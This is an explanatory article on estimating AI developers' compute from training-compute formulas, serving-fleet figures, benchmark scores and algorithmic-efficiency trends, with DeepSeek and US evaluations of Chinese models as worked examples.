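# Inferring an AI developer's compute from its models, prices and serving capacity

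## What is being estimated, and from what evidence?

AI developers train and run their models on thousands of specialized chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). The supply of this computing power, or compute, limits how large a model a developer can train and how many people can use it. Few developers publish how much they have. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI is the only leading laboratory to have directly disclosed its capacity over time in terms of electrical power. Outsiders infer the other laboratories' compute from test scores, prices, how fast a model writes, its traffic and the limits on its use.

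"A developer's compute" can mean any of three quantities. *Training compute* is the amount of arithmetic that went into one model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplications, while FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. The *serving fleet* is the set of chips that answer users' requests at a given time. *Total compute* is every chip the developer owns or rents, whether for research, training or serving. The last two are stocks of chips, while training compute is an amount of work, which a small cluster might do in a year and a large one in a month.

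Because chips differ, analysts often state such stocks in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's computing rate as a multiple of one Nvidia H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's total compute at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed, but how chips compare in practice also depends on the task. The analyst Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimated that one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of three to five Huawei Ascend chips when answering users, but of eight to ten when training a leading model, because training makes the whole cluster exchange results continuously.

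### DeepSeek's three numbers

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, has published figures that bear on two of the three quantities. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules (DeepSeek, 2024). The training took 2.788 million GPU-hours and came to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reports that the company's serving fleet averaged 226.75 machines of eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips, over one day in February 2025, with a peak of 2,224 chips. For total compute there is only an outside estimate. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts it at around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation GPUs, shared with High-Flyer.

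If that estimate is right, an analyst who took the training cluster for all of DeepSeek's compute would have been too low by a factor of 24, and one who used the serving fleet would have been off by slightly more. Adding the two together could count the same chips twice, because DeepSeek moved serving machines to research and training at night, when traffic fell.

The training figure also leaves out earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek stated in the same report. Press coverage nevertheless treated the rental value of those GPU-hours, $5.6 million, as the cost of building the model. Patel and colleagues estimated DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion.

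### Tokens, parameters and batches

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often parts of words, and developers charge by the token. The model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token, while a mixture of experts sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

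Serving a request has two stages. In prefill, the chips process the user's whole input in parallel, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time and must fetch parameters from memory again for each token. DeepSeek found that memory access was the bottleneck in decode. Operators process many requests together as a batch so that one fetch serves many users.

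A mixture of experts needs larger batches to get the same saving, because different tokens go to different experts. With a large batch, a system running V3 may have to load close to all 671 billion parameters, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025). So total parameters largely determine a serving system's memory requirement, and active parameters determine the arithmetic per token.

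Batch size also accounts for the difference between throughput, the number of tokens per second a machine produces for all its users together, and generation speed, the number each user receives. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* treat the two as competing goals that every serving system must balance. In DeepSeek's fleet, an eight-chip machine in decode generated about 14,800 tokens per second while each user received 20 to 22, so one machine was generating about 700 answers at once.

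### Two ways to calculate training compute

When the size of a model and the length of its training text are public, the calculation takes one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of a public database of AI models, explains the factor of six. To process a token, a model performs one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Training adds a backward pass through the same parameters, which calculates how to adjust them and takes twice as much computation, adding 4 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion gives the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP above.

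For a mixture-of-experts model, this formula overestimates compute if it uses total parameters instead of active ones. LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion total parameters but only about 48 billion active ones, and it was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. Cunningham estimated its training compute at 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using total parameters would have given 3.4 × 10²⁶, or 33 times as much. Even Cunningham's figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the formula omits some computation, including attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another.

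The other calculation starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak rate that a real workload achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or for the network, and Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large training runs. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model from 2020. The developer reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 days of work by one V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, at which a V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s, and a utilization of 30%:

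2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 50% utilization the result would be 1.35 × 10²². The choice of number format can change the estimate more than that. Both calculations are possible for DeepSeek-V3, so they can be compared. Its main training phase took 2.664 million GPU-hours, and an H800 has the same peak rate as an H100, about 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones. The parameter count gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies a utilization of 35% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of the heavy multiplication in 8-bit format. An outsider who therefore used the 8-bit peak and assumed an ordinary 40% utilization would have estimated 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the estimate from the parameter count. Epoch AI prefers the parameter count where it has the data, because the hardware method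 usually involves guessing the utilization.

The estimate also depends on which computation is counted. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) includes the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples the developer discards. Developers may leave out failed experiments and the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs they use to train a new one (distillation). Two developers could therefore report the same training compute after using very different amounts to develop their models.

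### What developers leave out

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its size is known once it is released. Developers of closed models, which users reach only through an app or a paid programming interface (API), usually disclose neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens. Of the 62 systems in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), all 35 open-weight ones had a figure for training compute, while 19 of the 27 closed ones had none.

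Such a figure may still rest on a guess. Moonshot AI, another Chinese laboratory, disclosed that its Kimi K3 model has 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, but not how many tokens it was trained on. Cunningham assumed 35 trillion, the number for LongCat. The formula then gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Cunningham's own figure is 2.4 × 10²⁵), but if Kimi K3 was trained on twice as many tokens, it also used twice as much compute. For LongCat, Meituan published the number of tokens and said that it had used more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips, but it did not publish the duration of the run or the utilization, so the result cannot be checked with the hardware formula.

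Such partial disclosure is common enough that *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers publish about training, gives no credit for naming the type of chip without the number used, or for naming the hardware a company generally uses. Developers disclose even less about serving. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only five companies described their model's architecture in detail, and that most did not publish total usage figures for their models.

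Outsiders fill these gaps with indirect signals, each of which bears on a particular quantity.

| Signal | What it bears on | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on benchmarks (standard tests) | Training compute | Better algorithms; distillation from a stronger model |
| Recall of obscure facts | Total parameters | Differences in training data |
| API price per token | Active parameters and the cost of serving | Prices below cost, or far above it |
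| Generation speed | Active parameters | The operator's choice of chips and batch size |
| Traffic, in users or tokens | Serving fleet | Unknown throughput per chip |
| Usage limits | Shortage or slack in the serving fleet | Limits with a commercial purpose |
| Chip purchases, data centers, power capacity, financial filings | Total compute | Rented, shared or smuggled chips |

Only the bottom row bears directly on total compute. To estimate total compute from a model or its traffic, an analyst also needs a ratio, such as the share of all computation that goes into the final training run. Cunningham thinks the final run may take a fifth or less of the computation needed to develop a model.

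### Errors that multiply

Epoch AI grades the entries in its database as "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative". Each grade stands for a 90% prediction interval, the range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. "Confident" means within 3x, or between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. "Likely" means within 10x and "Speculative" within 31x. For an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP, the Speculative range runs from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a nearly thousandfold difference.

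The grade depends on how much the estimator had to assume. If the developer reported everything except utilization, the entry stays Confident, because utilization is usually between 30 and 50% and cannot change the result much. The entry for MedBERT, a medical language model, drops to Likely because its paper reports one V100 running for one week but not the number format, which could change the answer by a factor of four. Epoch AI cites its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of Speculative, because it had only secondhand reports of the hardware and the duration. One grade covers training compute, parameters and dataset size together and reflects the least certain of them, so an entry with a low grade can still have an exactly correct parameter count.

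The ranges are factors, and not amounts to add or subtract, because both formulas are products. Doubling any one input doubles the result. If an analyst knows the parameters within 2x and the tokens within 2x, the estimate is off by 4x when both errors reach that limit in the same direction. When the errors are independent they partly cancel, and the 90% range for the product comes to about 2.7x. (The logarithms of the factors combine like the sides of a right triangle.)

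Dividing by an uncertain number also makes an estimate uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the number of chips in the country from the demand for AI, which requires dividing by the share of installed chips in use at any moment. It puts that share at 10 to 30%. With all other inputs fixed, the low end implies three times as many chips as the high end.

A developer with its own records can make a much more accurate estimate. The European Commission expects companies to estimate their training compute within 30%. But it also promises to protect confidential business information, so a regulator may receive precise figures that are not made public.

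### Export controls and the lag in the records

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and officials on both sides of that policy have reason to find out what chips Chinese laboratories have. Smuggling makes purchase records unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total compute.

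Evidence from these records also arrives late. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports, a gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A laboratory that received such chips in 2024 could have trained and released several models before then. Epoch AI's tracker of total compute does not yet make up for this delay, because at launch it covered the largest American developers but not the leading Chinese laboratories. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that those laboratories are within the tracker's intended scope.

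A laboratory with many new chips might release a much larger model, or suddenly relax its usage limits, months before any sign of the hardware appears in customs data or company filings. A better algorithm or a subsidy can produce similar changes, so a government could use them to decide where to look but would need other evidence that chips had arrived.

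## How can training compute be estimated from benchmark scores?

Developers that disclose neither their training tokens nor their chips usually still publish benchmark scores, and anyone with access to the model can measure more. Scores rise predictably with training compute within a family of models that a developer trains in the same way at several sizes. The relation is looser across families, but Epoch AI still uses it to fill gaps in its database when it knows little about a model's architecture, data or hardware.

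### Reading the curve backward

Epoch AI first collects models with known training compute, along with their scores on many benchmarks. For each benchmark it fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − x₀)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, x₀ is the value of x at which a model scores 50%, and a sets the steepness. Solving for x turns a score into an estimate of compute:

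x = x₀ + (1/a) × ln(score / (1 − score))

The result is the compute that a typical model in the reference set would have needed to reach that score. Epoch AI repeats this across benchmarks because one test can be misleading. It also cross-validates the estimates by holding out some scores and checking whether the fitted values remain reasonable.

The curve depends on which models are in the reference set. If many of them are old and inefficient, it will overestimate the compute used to train a new one. When estimating compute for leading models from 2024, Epoch AI therefore kept only reference models at least as algorithmically efficient as Llama 3, a family of open-weight models from Meta. The efficiency of the unknown model is still a guess. If its developer needed a third of the usual compute to reach a given score, the estimate will be three times the true figure.

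The last step is to combine the benchmark estimate with other evidence about the developer's resources. A cluster of 2,048 H800s, the size DeepSeek used for V3, can deliver about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 60 days at 40% of its 16-bit peak. If an analyst had good evidence that a laboratory trained on such a cluster for two months, they would have to lower a benchmark estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because that would be circular. The method places each unknown model on the fitted curve, so adding those models to the data would make the relation look tighter than it is. It would also hide progress in algorithms, since the method would treat an unusually efficient model as an ordinary one trained with more compute. Epoch AI's database records how it obtained each figure, so researchers can filter these estimates out.

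### An example with GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts can answer and most other people cannot. Epoch AI found that above 10²⁴ FLOP, scores rose by around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute. In the middle of the range, an analyst can use that slope in place of the full curve:

ratio of compute = 10^(difference in points / 12)

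A difference of 6 points therefore corresponds to 10^0.5, or about 3.2x.

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, scored 51%, and the smaller Llama 3.1-70B scored 45%. If the smaller model's compute were unknown, the slope would give an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ / 3.2, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is 1.5 times the 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI records. That is a good result, but Meta trained both models with much the same methods. The table applies the same calculation from Llama 3.1-405B to models from other developers.

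| Model | GPQA Diamond score | Compute implied by the slope (FLOP) | Compute in Epoch AI's records (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B (Meta) | 45% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5x too high |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 42% | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 6.8x too high |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 35% | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2x too low |
| Mistral Large (Mistral AI) | 34% | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.6x too low |
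| GPT-4, June 2023 version (OpenAI) | 33% | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 17x too low |

Some of the recorded compute figures are rough. Mistral Large's is based on a reported training budget of less than 20 million euros and an assumed utilization of 30%, and GPT-4's has a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if GPT-4's true compute were at the bottom of that interval, the slope's estimate would be too low by a factor of about 7. DeepSeek-V2 scored 9 points higher than GPT-4 with a twentieth of the compute, which is why Epoch AI restricts its reference set.

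### Noise, ceilings and floors

Scores also vary by chance. The standard errors in Epoch AI's GPQA results are mostly between 2 and 4 points. With a standard error of 3 points, the 90% interval is about 5 points either way, which corresponds to a factor of 2.6 in compute at this slope. When two models with this error are compared, the interval widens to about 7 points either way, or a factor of 3.8. Measurement noise on one benchmark alone can therefore push an estimate outside the 3x range of Epoch AI's "Confident" grade.

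Using more benchmarks reduces this part of the error. Nine tests with independent errors of the same size would reduce the 3.8x to about 1.6x. They would do little to reduce the errors in the table that come from differences in method, because an efficient model tends to score well on all the tests.

Noise in a benchmark score causes much larger errors in the compute estimate near the top of the benchmark, where the curve of score against compute is flat. If that curve is a sigmoid that rises by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at its midpoint, a 3-point error changes the estimate by 1.8x for a model that scores 50%. For a model that scores 95%, the same error means that the true compute could be 11 times lower (if the true score is 92%) or more than 90 times higher (if it is 98%).

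A nearly solved benchmark can do little to distinguish between models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, compared DeepSeek's R1 with OpenAI's GPT-5. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, R1 scored 87.5% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, R1 scored 16.7% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. An analyst with only the MMLU-Pro scores would have concluded that the models were nearly equal.

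Most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did no better on GPQA Diamond than random guessing. Llama 2-70B, trained with 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, scored 25%, the expected score for guessing among four options. Some models scored below chance because they handled the question format incorrectly. A score near 25% therefore supports only an upper limit on training compute.

### Pooling benchmarks on one scale

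Because developers' models soon outgrow any one benchmark, a comparison over several years needs many of them, and few models have taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, using 1,324 scores. Their formula gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

score of m on b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

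The function σ is again a sigmoid, so a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together. Models that have taken both an easy and a hard test link those tests, so two models can be compared even if they have no test in common. The scale's zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65.

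The fit uses no information about compute. That makes it possible to compare capability with training compute afterward, without the circularity described above. Ho and colleagues did this with the formula

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from additional compute and b the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three Llama generations, each of which Meta had trained at several sizes with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. A tenfold increase in compute then adds 0.39 units of capability. Conversely, if two developers use equally good algorithms, a gap of 0.2 units, about the spread of the ten best models in late 2025, corresponds to e^(0.2/0.168), or 3.3x in compute.

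However, k differed across the three generations, with values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, so the same gap could mean anything from 2.7x to 5.3x the training compute. The authors could not explain the low value, which came from Llama 3.1, the newest of the three. They also note that k may change with scale, in which case a slope measured on Llama models would not apply to much larger training runs.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this approach to continuously updated data. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch rescales multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and it corrects for known errors in the questions. If a model has several settings, such as how long it thinks, Epoch uses the best result on each benchmark. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell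 and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index to get better-justified uncertainty estimates (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The formula for the expected score is the same, but the fit now produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the published index is the mean of that range, with a 90% interval around it. The fit also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, and the noise shrinks as the expected score approaches 0 or 100%. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores outside that range carry little information.

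Benchmarks differ greatly in how sharply they separate models. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty on this scale. A model needs about 35 more index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same error in a score near the midpoint therefore shifts the capability estimate much less on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML.

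The new method's noise model cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces such scores with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 11 points higher than one of 99%, more than half the distance between the two anchor models. A model's other scores will limit the effect on its estimate, but the newest models have the most scores of 100%.

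A more basic doubt is whether a single number can summarize a model's capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse on a test of identifying where photographs were taken, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the photograph test. An index with many programming tests will therefore make a developer that concentrates on programming appear to have used more compute. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also question the statistics. They point out that item response theory, the family of methods behind these indices, was developed for human exams, and that data from AI benchmarks often look quite different.

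### Months behind the frontier

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports a model's capability as how many months it trails the best American models. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and concluded that it lagged by about 8 months. Its overall performance was similar to GPT-5's, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier.

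The evaluation covered nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI also uses item response theory, but works with individual questions instead of average scores and gives every question the same slope. The probability that model i solves question j is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's capability and δⱼ is the question's difficulty. CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, counting each domain equally, and drew a trend line through the best American models. A Chinese model's lag is its horizontal distance from that line.

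On the resulting scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 14 times those of DeepSeek V4. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 would succeed about 7% of the time.

DeepSeek reported better results. On the benchmarks it had chosen, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out that the text of DeepSeek's technical paper put the lag at 3 to 6 months.

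The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It contrasted the widening gap CAISI reported with an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. CAISI responds to the charge of selection by saying that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. Committing in advance rules out picking tests on which DeepSeek happened to do badly, but the size of the gap still depends on how the benchmarks are weighted.

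In the V4 evaluation, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning each counted for a fifth of the total, and each was measured by a single benchmark. V4 did poorly on both, scoring 32% against GPT-5.5's 71% in cybersecurity and 46% against 79% in abstract reasoning. CAISI had run only part of the cybersecurity test on V4 and estimated the rest statistically. In mathematics, V4 scored 96 or 97% on all three tests, ahead of Opus 4.6 on each, but the best models were so close to 100% that these tests could hardly have shown a gap in either direction. The 8-month lag therefore depends heavily on a few difficult tests. Relying on them may be the right choice, since those are the tests that can still distinguish leading models, but a different set of difficult tests could have produced a different lag.

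The estimated lag between models can vary with the domain. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the Chinese company's model, released in June 2026, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in cybersecurity to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The lag was thus about six months overall and four in cybersecurity.

### From months to FLOP

To turn a lag into compute, an analyst needs to know how fast the frontier is moving, how much capability additional compute buys, and whether the two developers use equally good algorithms. Ho and colleagues provide figures for the first two. They found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, so 8 months correspond to 0.37 units. If the algorithms are equally good, and if the same rate and slope hold for the models CAISI tested, the ratio of compute is

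e^(0.37 / 0.168) ≈ 9

DeepSeek would then have trained V4 with about a ninth of the compute behind the best American model of the time. The highest value of k gives a 6x difference in compute, and the lowest gives 21x. The rate of progress is also uncertain. There are signs that it roughly doubled in the spring of 2024, to 0.69 units a year, and at that rate 8 months of progress would correspond to a 15x difference in compute.

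The assumption about algorithms matters even more. Ho and colleagues attribute about 0.30 of the 0.55 units a year to better algorithms. If DeepSeek's methods were also 8 months behind, that lag would account for 0.20 of the 0.37 units, and the rest would imply a compute ratio of 2.7x. If DeepSeek's methods were better than its American competitors' methods, the ratio would be more than 9x. The test scores fit all these cases equally well.

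The choice of benchmarks also affects the estimated compute ratio. With equal algorithms, a lag of 3 months, the low end of DeepSeek's own estimate, would imply a ratio of 2.3x, while CAISI's estimate of 8 months would imply 9x. To convert the ratio into FLOP, the analyst needs to know the leading model's training compute, which its developer has usually not published either.

### Reasoning models and tuned scores

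All these conversions are based on models that got most of their ability from pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, developers have added large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reinforcement learning counts toward training compute, but it raises scores at a different rate than pretraining. Epoch AI's database records computation spent on later fine-tuning in a separate column.

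DeepSeek built both the original R1 and its May 2025 update, R1-0528, on the same pretrained V3 model. In CAISI's tests, the update raised the GPQA score from 72.6% to 81.3%. At the slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in training compute, that gain would imply 5.3 times as much compute, though DeepSeek had not repeated the pretraining.

Reasoning models also use more computation on each answer, because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they reply. Their scores rise with the length of this reasoning. An analyst who ignores this change can misjudge training compute by orders of magnitude. GPT-5.5 scored 96% on GPQA Diamond in CAISI's tests, 45 percentage points more than Llama 3.1-405B scored in Epoch AI's. Extending the slope that far would imply that GPT-5.5 took 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to train. All the chips that OpenAI is estimated to have had at the end of 2025, running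 at 40% of their 16-bit peak, would have needed more than nine years to do that much computation.

A fair comparison would hold the amount of reasoning constant. CAISI partly does this by giving models the same token budget on multi-step tasks, although it sets them to their highest reasoning levels. The ECI instead takes each model's best score from any setting, so a model's index can rise when its developer adds a setting with longer reasoning, even if its training hasn't changed.

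The obvious remedy is to fit new curves to reasoning models alone. CAISI does this for its trend lines, which start with OpenAI's o1, the first leading model of this type. This is harder for compute estimates, because they require reference models whose training compute is known. Such data is scarcest for recent closed models, according to a reply in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Open-weight models could fill the gap, but many come from Chinese laboratories, whose methods may differ from those of American developers. Distillation is a further complication, and Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when they related capability to compute.

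Developers can also raise a score without making the model generally more capable, by training on problems that resemble a public benchmark. Tests that evaluators keep private offer some protection against this. DeepSeek V4 was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified (74% against 79%), but 16 points behind on PortBench (44% against 60%), a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

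Tuning could explain this pattern, but the Chinese models may also lack the skills needed to port whole programs for other reasons. Two tests are too few to decide between these explanations. Scores can also depend on the prompt. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

Private tests are of limited use to outsiders who want to estimate compute. Fitting a curve requires running the test on a range of models whose training compute is known, and only the evaluator can do that. Everyone else has to use public benchmarks, which are the easiest to tune for.

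## How far do better algorithms distort the estimate?

A developer can raise a model's score with more training compute or with methods that get more out of the same compute. *Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little training compute a method needs to reach a given capability. Researchers combine it with the physical quantity in a single measure:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

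The gain is relative to a reference method or date. If a new method needs a quarter of the reference method's compute to reach the same score, its gain is 4. A model trained with the new method using 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP, so it should score as well as a model trained with the reference method using 10²⁵ FLOP.

A score depends only on effective compute. In the formula used above to relate capability to training compute, C = k × ln(training compute) + b, the term b can move inside the logarithm:

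C = k × ln(e^(b/k) × training compute)

The factor e^(b/k) is the efficiency gain. C and k determine the product in the brackets, but not efficiency and compute separately. To get from a score to FLOP, an analyst therefore needs a separate estimate of efficiency. Analysts usually base it on the model's release date and an average rate of progress.

### How fast efficiency improves

The best-known rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, along with their results at predicting text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older test collection. A model's prediction error falls as its parameters N and training tokens D increase. The authors treated each year of progress as if it enlarged both:

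N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the rates of progress. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, adding the two rates gives the rate for effective compute. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x, with an interval from 1.8x to 6.3x.

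The 2025 *Rosetta Stone* study by Ho and colleagues used benchmark scores instead. It attributes a gain of 0.30 capability units a year to better algorithms. With the average k from the Llama models, 0.168, this is equivalent to a gain of e^(0.30/0.168), or about 6x a year. Llama 2's k gives 4x and Llama 3.1's gives 20x. With statistical error, the range is 1x to 50x.

They also estimated k from all models with known training compute, which gave 0.22 and reduced the gain to 2.7x. This approach is biased because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line fitted to all of them includes some of the effect of better algorithms in the effect of compute.

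MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly later developers can match an existing score with less compute. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, used models from 2023 to 2025 and a series of score levels on Artificial Analysis's index. For each level, it fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median gain was 16x a year and a weighted average was about 60x, but the levels in the full post ranged from 2x to 30,000x. A critic in the post's discussion took that spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and also noted that later models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks and to use reasoning, which moves some of the compute from training to answering.

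Fitting trend lines through a few models can make a difference between developers look like progress over time. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that difference were a monthly trend, training efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, a year. The 2024 statistical model has a related weakness because it assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time.

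Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed this literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. His best guess was 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. That guess is higher than the 2024 figure partly because it includes gains from post-training, the stages after pretraining. Ho called the evidence shoddy.

Several other estimates are close to 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* presents three of them, with halving times of 6 to 8 months, as independent. But one is a guess of 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Another, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on how fast the price of running open models fell after adjusting for cheaper hardware. This is evidence about how efficiently models answer questions, which can improve without any change in training.

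### Gains that appear only at large scale

If efficiency improved 10x a year, it would have improved about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, though the two designs are recognizably similar. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of such gains by removing known improvements from a small model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had each reduced compute by less than 2x. Their effects also overlapped, so the combined gain was 7.9x rather than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

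The team then trained two designs at several sizes: the Transformer, on which current language models are based, and its predecessor, the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The advantage of an early Transformer extrapolates to 352x at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. Developers also learned to train smaller models on more text for the same compute, which brought a further 3.7x gain at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain between 2012 and 2023, which is 3,360x, or 2.1x a year.

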